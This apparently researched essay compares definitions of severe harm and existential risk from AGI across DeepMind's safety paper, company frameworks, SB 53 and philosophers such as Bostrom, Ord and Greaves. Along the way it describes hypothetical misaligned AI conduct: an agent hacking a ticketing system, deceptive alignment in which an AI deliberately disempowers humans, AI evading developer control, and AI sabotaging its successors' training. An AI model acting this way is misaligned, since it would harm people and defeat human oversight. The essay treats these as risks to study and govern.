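# Severe Harm and Existential Risk from Artificial General Intelligence: Definitions, Requirements and Arguments

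## What "severe harm" and "existential risk" mean in AI safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of them warn that it could do great damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent the worst of that damage. It defines severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and gives existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples. The passage does not specify how large a harm must be to count as severe, or whether anything short of killing everyone would count as destroying humanity.

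### From car crashes to existential risks

Shah and colleagues describe a scale of harm. At the lower end are harms that happen regularly, which they do not count as severe. For example, a self-driving car crash does not qualify because human drivers already have fatal crashes regularly. At the upper end are existential risks. Shah and colleagues write that society should decide where between the two severe harm begins, based on how much risk it will tolerate and what it regards as harm. Some companies and legislatures set numerical thresholds.

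Car crashes fall outside severe harm because they are frequent, and existential risks fall within it because the damage would be permanent. Size matters only indirectly. Road crashes together kill more people in a year than most disasters do, but each one is small and familiar, and carmakers and regulators can learn from it before the next. Shah and colleagues think developers should handle most AI risks in roughly this way, by releasing systems in stages, watching for trouble and then tightening the safeguards. Severe harms are those for which they think this method fails, because the first case would already do too much damage.

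*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp disciplinary boundary between catastrophic or existential risks and all other risks. This objection is to dividing up the research, and it is mostly compatible with ranking harms by severity. Shah and colleagues already treat severity as a matter of degree, and they say that the risks they leave out are important too. They concentrate on severe harm because it calls for different preparation.

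### What counts as AGI, and where AI stands

For concreteness, Shah and colleagues choose a level they call Exceptional AGI, which means an AI system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The level comes from a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that a Competent system on this scale reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults and an Expert system the 90th. A system qualifies by its performance alone, so it need not be conscious. It also need not be deployed in the real world, since legal or ethical objections could keep a capable system out of use.

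Other definitions set a lower bar. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% against that standard. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of its paper, defines AGI more loosely than the paper does, as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

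Partly for this reason, people at the leading companies disagreed in late 2026 about whether AGI had arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to judge whether Astra qualified, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Two weeks later Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind and co-wrote its 2025 paper, called such a declaration premature, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Legg is a director of the institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain and adds that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, though the directors expect those gaps to close soon. Another director, Demis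 Hassabis, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

A system could beat nearly all professionals at hundreds of tasks and still fail to meet the institute's standard because it gets a few simple things wrong. In 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made a related criticism of the scale from Morris and colleagues, which treats a system as either narrow or general. They proposed five levels of generality instead.

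An AI model can pose a risk of severe harm whether or not people agree that it is AGI. Shah and colleagues point out that different severe harms depend on different capabilities, so no single level of ability marks when the danger begins. In April 2025, they cited early evidence that existing models did not meaningfully help bad actors cause severe harm. By September 2026, Fried reports, OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that threshold. The rating means that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

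### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues sort the ways AI could cause harm into four areas, based on the kind of remedy each needs. The remedy depends largely on who, if anyone, is at fault.

- Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, against the developer's wishes. A hacker who gets an AI system to help with a cyberattack is misusing it.
- Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. In an example from Dragan and colleagues, a person asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and it hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already occupy.
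- Mistakes are harms that the AI system causes without knowing that it will. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. AI systems might take over more and more political and economic responsibilities until people had gradually lost control, without anyone having intended it.

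The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use broadly. An AI system knows something if the reason for its behavior lies in the system or in its training, even if the system could not put that reason into words. A system can therefore be misaligned without having a plan or anything like malice, as when a loan-screening system has absorbed a bias against a minority group. A chatbot that jokes about death to someone who, unknown to it, is at a funeral has made a mistake, because the relevant fact lay outside the system.

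The paper addresses only misuse and misalignment. Both involve an adversary (a person in misuse, the AI system in misalignment) that looks for ways around safeguards, whereas mistakes do not. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to work about as well on AI errors as on human ones. They also think defenses strong enough to stop an attacker should usually stop an accident. They allow for exceptions, mainly military uses and scientific research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone understands the danger.

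The plan leaves out structural risks for a different reason. These risks often need new norms or institutions, which no developer can supply alone, and each may need its own solution. Their absence reflects the limits of what a company can do with technical tools and is not evidence that they are less serious.

The areas also overlap, and Shah and colleagues say that the list is not exhaustive. A misaligned AI system might recruit a malicious person to help it, which would combine misalignment with misuse. The four areas describe causes, so the same outcome can fall into more than one. Loss of control, a separate category in some other documents, falls into three. It counts as misuse if someone deliberately brings it about, as misalignment if an AI system takes control against its developer's intent, and as a structural risk if people gradually hand over control.

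### Harm and risk, severity and permanence

A harm is something bad that happens, and a risk is the possibility of a harm. A factory with a cracked boiler runs a risk of explosion even on days when nothing explodes. The size of a risk depends on both how likely the harm is and how large it would be, so someone can believe that AGI could cause severe harm but very probably will not.

AI safety writing often blurs harm and risk. Shah and colleagues switch between "severe harms" and "severe risks", and they describe existential risks as destroying humanity, although strictly speaking only an event could do so, not the risk of it. It is clearer to call an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential an "existential catastrophe", and the risk of such an event an "existential risk". Long-term potential here means the range of good futures still open to humanity. Shah and colleagues cite the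 philosopher Toby Ord for the term "existential risk", which Ord, like Nick Bostrom before him, defines by the loss of that potential and not by the number of deaths. "Catastrophic risk" is a wider term for the risk of any very large harm, including harm from which humanity might recover.

An existential catastrophe has to be both severe, meaning that it does great damage, and permanent, meaning that the damage can never be undone. The Black Death was one of the most severe events on record, killing a large share of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but the population eventually recovered and passed its earlier level. The loss of most of Sophocles' plays is probably permanent, but nobody would say it significantly harmed humanity.

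DeepMind's scale combines severity and irreversibility. Harms rank higher as they become more severe, and those at the very top must also be irreversible. This doesn't affect the choice of examples, since anything that permanently destroys humanity is plainly severe. It matters more in the middle of the scale, where two disasters could kill the same number of people but only one might leave the survivors able to rebuild. Ranking them by death toll would treat them as equal, although far more is at stake in the one without recovery.

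### Three permanent outcomes

An existential catastrophe could take at least three forms. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but can never rebuild an adequate civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people survive but lose meaningful influence over their future and have no realistic way to regain it.

Extinction, collapse and disempowerment can each happen without the other two. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone would cause extinction, but it would leave no survivors to live in the ruins or under anyone's rule. Collapse would happen alone if a few million people survived in self-governing farming villages, but neither they nor their descendants could ever restore modern medicine, industry or science. Disempowerment would happen alone if everyone now alive went on living in comfort and civilization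 ran well, perhaps better than before, but AI systems made every important decision and no vote, strike or lawsuit could change what they did.

The last two outcomes overlap somewhat, since villagers who can never rebuild have arguably also lost influence over their future. But the villagers lack the means to rebuild, whereas the comfortable population is surrounded by means and has no say over how they are used. The three definitions are independent, but this doesn't imply that the outcomes would occur independently. A later disaster might more easily wipe out a collapsed society, and people without power might not stay comfortable.

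In everyday English, "permanently destroy humanity" suggests extinction and perhaps collapse. The phrase fits disempowerment badly, because a healthy population of billions that has lost power has not been destroyed in the ordinary sense. But disempowerment is central to the danger that most concerns Shah and colleagues, which they call deceptive alignment. In deceptive alignment, an AI system pursues a long-term goal that it knows people do not want, and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. Reading "destroy humanity" as "destroy humanity's long-term potential" includes that case, provided the disempowerment is permanent.

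Slower harms are harder to classify. The structural risks that Shah and colleagues list include a gradual loss of human control and the lock-in of dictatorships, where lock-in means that a state of affairs can no longer be changed once established. Either could be permanent, but they define severe harm by what an incident does, and a change spread over decades may contain no single incident large enough to qualify. They note that the items on their list "may or may not count as severe harm".

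## The thresholds that companies and laws use

Shah and colleagues left society to decide where severe harm begins. Several companies and legislatures have set thresholds for their own purposes, and these vary widely. The lowest are just above 50 deaths or serious injuries, OpenAI's main safety policy starts at thousands, and some of the most important documents give no figure.

### The definitions side by side

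Three of the leading developers have written policies for the gravest risks from their frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the day: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, as current. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations.

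The most influential American law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. Later proposals have largely reused its definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the law. One of these proposals is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026).

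Two earlier laws take a different approach. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "systemic risk" from general-purpose AI models. The broader US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires federal officials to assess threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts, along with dangers from emerging technologies.

| Document | Term | Threshold | Further conditions |
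|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None in the definition |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses | A single incident |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic risk | No number; existential threats and the destabilization of global systems are examples | None |
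| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Significant harm and severe harm | No number and no definition | Severe ranks above significant |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident, involving one of three kinds of conduct by the model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with cyber weapons added |
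| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No number; a significant impact on the EU market | Tied to the most capable general-purpose models; able to spread at scale |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Global catastrophic risk | No number; significant harm or a setback to human civilization worldwide | "Events or incidents" |

OpenAI's two documents give very different figures, though both use the phrase "severe harm". The "thousands" of deaths in the Preparedness Framework means at least two thousand, which is 40 times the 50 deaths in the Frontier Governance Framework, and the dollar figures differ by at least 200-fold. OpenAI acknowledges in the Frontier Governance Framework that its other policy may define catastrophic risk differently. It wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet the baseline requirements of American and European law, and uses the Preparedness Framework to set out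 its own approach, which sometimes goes further than the law. The 50-death figure is only one example of what the Frontier Governance Framework covers, so a smaller harm could still qualify.

Anthropic makes a similar split. Its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and it deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. A footnote comes close to giving a numerical threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, since Anthropic is concerned with those that could have consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, so this threshold is roughly a thousand times higher than OpenAI's. But the world recovered from COVID-19, so Anthropic evidently counts some recoverable disasters as catastrophes.

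Yet Anthropic has used the lower figure when addressing lawmakers. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company was promoting. The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened to cause about $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

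In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels" to its framework, which mark the point where a model might cause significant but not severe harm. They sit below its older "critical capability levels", which concern severe harm. The framework's glossary explains both kinds of capability level but doesn't define significant or severe harm, so readers have to guess whether either begins at fifty deaths or fifty thousand.

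New York and Illinois have laws that resemble California's SB 53. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the governor then negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding obligations of this kind. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the closely related statutes that this clause targets.

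The European definition is the broadest in the table. A risk can be systemic because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". A Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's governance document covers the same four.

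### From a harm to a safeguard

A developer needs to identify a dangerous model before it causes thousands of deaths. In their policies, companies therefore start with a harm and derive from it something that staff can test before release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does this in four steps.

1. The harm threshold settles how bad an outcome has to be.
2. A threat model describes how a particular actor or system could cause an outcome that bad.
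3. A capability threshold states what an AI model would have to be able to do before the threat model became realistic.
4. A safeguard is what the company must have in place once a model can do it.

In its biological and chemical category, for example, OpenAI is concerned about attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training to create known threats. OpenAI must then have strong security and protections against misuse before it releases the model. At the higher "Critical" threshold, where millions of people could die, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

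Companies use the number of deaths in the first two steps. After that, evaluators test for an ability and don't need to estimate how many people a given model might kill. Changing the harm threshold would therefore mainly change which threats a company prepares for. Anthropic's policy may be an example. When the company rewrote it in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic gave no explanation, but suggest that it may now think these dangers are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Google, which differ from Anthropic on how severe a harm must be, both set capability thresholds for cyberattacks.

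Severity is one of five tests that a danger must pass before OpenAI tracks it closely. There must also be a plausible causal path to the harm and a way to measure the relevant capability. The danger must be new, meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". This is the closest the Preparedness Framework comes to requiring permanent harm, but a sudden disaster qualifies even if everyone recovers from it within a few years.

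One of OpenAI's three tracked categories covers AI systems that speed up AI research, including research on improving themselves. This category does not specify a number of deaths. At its Critical threshold, new capabilities could arrive faster than the company could oversee them, creating risks to "maintaining human control of the AI system itself". OpenAI made this a separate category in 2025 partly because it thought the risk might be impossible to remedy.

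Google follows the same sequence. It identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each critical level at the minimum capabilities a model would need to take one of those paths. For weapons and cyberattacks, a model reaches the level when it adds "expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of an enormous disaster could count as much as a large chance of a lesser one. Because Google has not published a definition of "severe", outsiders cannot check where it has set the level.

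SB 53 sets the harm threshold but lets large developers choose their own capability thresholds and safeguards. They must publish how they assess dangerous capabilities and what they do about them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

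The same definition would have more force in the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organizations to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the danger were present or impending, the secretary of commerce could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time after a full one. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would instead have to persuade a federal judge. Another bipartisan bill would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An overly broad definition does little harm if it only triggers paperwork, but both sides have more reason to dispute the wording when it can be used to take a product off the market.

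### Three invented cases

Suppose an AI agent carries out a cyberattack with nobody supervising it, and 60 people die in the resulting disruption. A foreseeable risk of this event would be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because more than 50 people die in one incident and the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the relevant kinds of conduct. The FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's governance document would cover it too. The death toll would fall far short of the thousands in the Preparedness Framework, and few people would describe the event as a fundamental destabilization of global systems. Google might class it as significant, severe or neither.

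Small changes to the story take it outside the California law. SB 53 applies only if the model does one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or
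- it evades the control of its developer or user.

If a person directs the cyberattack and the model only helps, the first item doesn't apply because a cyberattack isn't on the list of weapons, and the second doesn't apply because a human is in charge. The FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap by adding cyber weapons to the first item. If the 60 people die because of an AI system's error, neither text clearly covers the case, since a human who made the same error would not normally be guilty of murder or assault. Therefore, however many people died, most of what Shah and colleagues call mistakes would fall outside both definitions.

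Suppose that a fault in a widely used AI system stops businesses from taking payments for several weeks. Nobody dies, but the economy loses $300 billion. That is severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which counts all economic damage. The loss is also 300 times the dollar threshold in SB 53, but it probably doesn't count under that law. The threshold covers only damage to property or loss of it, and a shop that misses a month's sales has not obviously lost any property. A fall in share prices wouldn't count either, because the law excludes lost equity value, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. A fault is also not on the law's list of conduct.

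So a lower threshold does not always make a definition broader. OpenAI's threshold is much higher than California's, but in this case its definition covers a harm that the law leaves out. To trigger safeguards at OpenAI, however, the company would also need a threat model linking the outage to a capability that it tracks, and an ordinary software fault might not have one.

In the last case, governments and companies hand over more and more decisions to AI systems over thirty years, until the public can no longer change how it is governed. The economy grows throughout, and there is no attack, accident or death. SB 53 doesn't apply, because there is no incident and no physical or financial harm. Its clause about evading control doesn't cover the case either, because the evasion must still lead to the 50 casualties or the $1 billion in damage. The outcome might well pass the test for irremediable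 harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it would fail the test for severity.

Definitions without numbers fit this story better. If the change could never be reversed, it would fit Anthropic's "existential threats", and it would plainly affect "society as a whole" in the European sense, although a regulator would have to trace it to particular AI models. Another American bill might also cover it, because the bill's central term includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "serious erosions of civil liberties and competition", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The 2022 Act is less helpful because its wording, which is almost the same as DeepMind's, refers to incidents or events, and this story has none.

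### The single-incident condition

Besides slow political change, the words "a single incident" can also exclude separate small harms with a large total. If a model helped with a thousand separate crimes in a year, each of which killed one person, the total would be 20 times the number in SB 53, but each incident would fall far below it. Fraud is harder to classify. If copies of one AI system stole $10,000 from each of a million people, the victims would lose $10 billion, and a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or a million. The definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53 include "critical safety incident" but not "incident" on its own, and the FRONTIER Act does not define "incident" either.

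Without the single-incident condition, almost every successful model would pose a catastrophic risk by definition. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular AI systems, and any product used so widely will eventually contribute to more than 50 deaths, as cars and ladders do. Focusing on one incident also gives investigators a date, a place and a chain of causes to examine. However, it leaves harms that accumulate over many small incidents to other laws, if any apply.

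OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require the harm to come from a single incident. It describes the biological and chemical danger in terms of the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, so a model that made moderately deadly attacks more common could reach the threshold through their combined toll. The framework can omit the single-incident condition partly because its threshold is so high, since small harms are less likely to add up by accident to thousands of deaths than to 51.

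None of the numerical definitions has an upper limit. SB 53, for example, gives a developer the same basic duties whether its model might kill 51 people or everyone. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so human extinction would exceed a threshold of 50 deaths more than 160 million times over, and one of 2,000 about four million times over. OpenAI's two documents differ from each other by a much smaller ratio than either differs from the outcome that Shah and colleagues put at the top of their scale.

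The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring the outside organizations to weigh a risk's magnitude as well as its probability against a model's benefits. A threat to billions of people would then be acceptable only if its probability were minuscule or the model's benefits were extraordinary. But the bill contains no rule for comparing a small chance of extinction with a larger chance of a few hundred deaths.

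### Low thresholds and permanence

The main argument for a low threshold is that people can apply it. Investigators can count deaths and insurers can price damage, but reasonable people could disagree indefinitely about whether global systems had been fundamentally destabilized. Vague terms are a particular problem when legal duties depend on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a proposed framework in which rules on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all rest on an undefined "severe risk". It notes that American officials have still not settled what counts as a reportable cyber incident, four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report them. The same problem arises with a legal duty that senators were discussing in September 2026, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent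 harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

Low thresholds also give regulators more evidence. Disasters that kill 60 people happen often enough to study, and one caused by AI could expose a weakness that might later cause something much worse. Under a law that applied only to threats against civilization, there might never be an incident to report. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.

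Specifying a precise number of deaths helps less than it seems to, because these laws are about risk, and estimates of that risk can still be imprecise. A regulator can count deaths after an incident, but a developer has to judge beforehand whether there is a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50. That judgment depends on tests of what a model can do, and the Institute for Security and Technology also complains that there are no agreed methods for testing for loss of control, or even for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and weapons.

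A threshold determines when a special power applies and does not make smaller harms legal. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would leave generally applicable state laws in place. Any cutoff will still look arbitrary at the edge. TechSpot joked that, under Anthropic's draft, killing 49 people and causing $999 million in damage apparently isn't a problem, but the joke slightly misrepresents how thresholds generally work.

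A more serious objection is that a low threshold can divert attention from the worst outcomes. OpenAI says it set a high threshold for this reason, so that the gravest risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and it uses other safety measures for lesser harms. A safety team that must prepare for every possible incident with 51 casualties will have less time for the few that could kill millions. But a higher threshold only partly solves the problem, because deaths and dollars don't measure whether the damage is permanent. An earthquake that kills 5,000 people exceeds every numerical threshold in the table even though a country can rebuild after it, while the thirty-year loss of public control, which might be permanent, exceeds none.

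Some of the company documents address permanence in their threat models, but not in their definitions of harm. The clearest example is Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, which concerns sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For instance, an AI system might tamper with the training of its successors. Nobody would be hurt at the time, but humanity's chances of avoiding a catastrophe would be permanently lower. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned systems separately.

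These provisions are harder to enforce than a threshold based on a death toll. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with independent review only in narrow circumstances. For now, the definitions that address permanence depend heavily on the judgment of the companies they are supposed to restrain, and the definitions that an outside authority can most easily enforce don't cover it.

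The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is the only law in the table that names a permanent outcome. In addition to global catastrophic risk, it defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. That definition does not cover a collapse from which the survivors could never recover or a permanent loss of human control.

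## What it means to destroy humanity's future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", has always defined it to include more than extinction. Most later definitions do too, because some futures with survivors seem about as bad as a future without any. It is hard to say which futures are that bad, and even harder to say who would have to survive for humanity to have a future.

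### From Bostrom to Ord

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A risk is endurable if people could recover from the damage or cope with it, and terminal if it would kill them or permanently ruin their prospects. Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are global and terminal, so a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover.

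The second half of that definition covers three kinds of disaster in which something survives, unlike the sudden extinction that Bostrom called a "bang". In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into a far more advanced "posthuman" civilization. In a "shriek", such a civilization arises but lacks most of what would have been worth having. In a "whimper", it arises but gradually loses nearly everything people value.

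Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, added two qualifications, that extinction had to be "premature" and that the lost potential had to be for "desirable future development". Because of the first, Bostrom would count it as an existential success if humanity achieved a reasonably large part of what it could before physics made life impossible. The second clarifies that a rich and powerful civilization can suffer an existential catastrophe. Humanity might reach technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature, and still waste almost all the value it could have produced. It might also stagnate before reaching maturity, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects later.

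Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives the shortest definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord defines both the catastrophe and the risk, whereas Bostrom had defined only the risk. Ord's definition doesn't mention extinction separately, since an extinct species has no potential left. In passages that Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, Ord includes cases with a remote chance of recovery, provided that very little of the potential remains, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague.

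For Ord, an event can destroy humanity's future without looking like a disaster at the time. If humanity could do far better than it does today, making the present state of civilization permanent would qualify. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may ruin the child's life. *What is existential security?* lists Ord's three outcomes as extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Unrecoverable dystopia is a broader category than permanent disempowerment because people might choose a dystopia for themselves, for instance by handing the world over to machines without realizing that the machines could not feel anything.

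Many people still say "existential" when they mean extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites Bostrom's broad definition and then uses the two terms interchangeably, because extinction is its subject. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever that term will do, since everyone understands it.

### Why extinction is too narrow

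In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves tests the main proposed definitions against difficult cases. The simplest defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. One problem is that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction would be catastrophic. Another is that if our descendants evolved so far that biologists no longer classed them as *Homo sapiens*, the species would be extinct, but nothing bad need have happened to anyone.

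Greaves therefore moves to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The term "Earth-originating" includes people who have settled other planets, since they would still have a future if Earth became uninhabitable. It also excludes unrelated alien civilizations, so their survival would not count as making up for the loss of everyone here.

This version handles extinction well but leaves out bad outcomes in which humanity does not go extinct early. Some seem about as bad as extinction, such as an unrecoverable collapse or a miserable world dictatorship that never ends. Another is a permanent fall in the number of people the planet can support, which extreme climate change might cause.

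Cotton-Barratt and Ord add a case in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and makes rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Most of the damage happened when the regime took power, and after that some disaster was bound to kill everyone. If only extinction counted, the catastrophe would be the eruption rather than the takeover.

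### Actual value, and a kind act that ends badly

To include such cases, Greaves uses extinction as a benchmark and looks for events that are about as bad. The most direct definition of an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is how much better the future would have been without the catastrophe than if everyone had died at once, painlessly.

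This definition is too broad, because it can count trivial acts as existential catastrophes. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. The stranger gets home a minute later and conceives a different child, whose grandchild founds a permanent world dictatorship a century from now. Helping the stranger led to the loss of most of the future's value, so it meets the definition.

Greaves finds this result "arguably a little strange" but is not sure it is wrong. It gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads, because nobody could have foreseen the dictatorship, and leaving the stranger at the curb was just as likely to produce one. Still, most of us would rather say that a harmless act led to a catastrophe than call the act itself a catastrophe.

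One way to get that answer is to count only the harm within the event. This works fairly well for a tsunami, where the deaths are part of what we mean by the event, but it fails for existential catastrophes, which do most of their damage afterwards, throughout the future they ruin. Another way is to require that the chain of causes be reasonably predictable. But Greaves argues that once predictability matters, it may be more natural to talk about expected value.

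### A dictatorship that is 90% likely to be permanent

The expected value of the future is the average value of the ways it might go, weighted by their probabilities. On the expected-value definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that removes a large fraction of it. Greaves gives a formula, which in simplified notation is:

E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)]

The left side is the expected value the event removes. The right side is the amount immediate, painless extinction would remove, multiplied by α, the fraction we are prepared to call large. Greaves suggests that either 90% or 50% would be a reasonable choice for α.

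Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 units and immediate extinction would reduce that to 0. A dictatorship then takes over the world. On the best evidence, there is a 90% chance that it is permanent, which would make the future worth 5 units, and a 10% chance that people soon overthrow it, which would make the future worth 100 again. The expected value after the takeover is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100, or 14.5 units, so the takeover has reduced the future's expected value by 85.5 units.

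If α is 50%, the takeover is an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, regardless of what happens later. If α is 90%, it narrowly fails to qualify as one, though it would qualify if the regime were crueler or the chance of escape smaller.

On the actual-value definition, the takeover was an existential catastrophe if the regime lasts, because it will then have reduced the future's value by 95 units, but not if the regime falls soon. Until then, people living under the regime can say only that there is a 90% chance that an existential catastrophe has already happened. They may have to wait centuries to find out, and if the regime is permanent, they can never be completely sure.

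| Stage | Expected value of the future | On the expected-value definition (α = 50%) | On the actual-value definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 100 | | |
| Just after the takeover | 14.5 | Existential catastrophe | 90% likely to be one |
| If the hope of escape later disappears | 5 | A second existential catastrophe | The takeover was one |
| If people overthrow the regime instead | 100 | The takeover was still one, but a great gain followed | The takeover was not one |

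The third row follows Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who accept that one dictatorship can involve two existential catastrophes. The loss of hope removes 9.5 of the remaining 14.5 units, about two-thirds. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term for the last row is "existential eucatastrophe", which means an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. They think the origin of life was probably one. The term comes from Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better.

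The expected-value definition is more useful for making decisions, because people can apply it with the information they have, whereas the actual-value definition requires knowing how the future turns out. The choice matters less for assessing risk, since both definitions imply that a takeover like this is well worth preventing.

### Raised odds and bad news

Oddly, under the expected-value definition, an event can also be an existential catastrophe merely because it makes extinction more likely. Suppose a government switches on a machine that has an 80% chance of killing everyone, and by luck everyone survives. Switching it on was still an existential catastrophe, because it removed about 80% of the expected value of the future.

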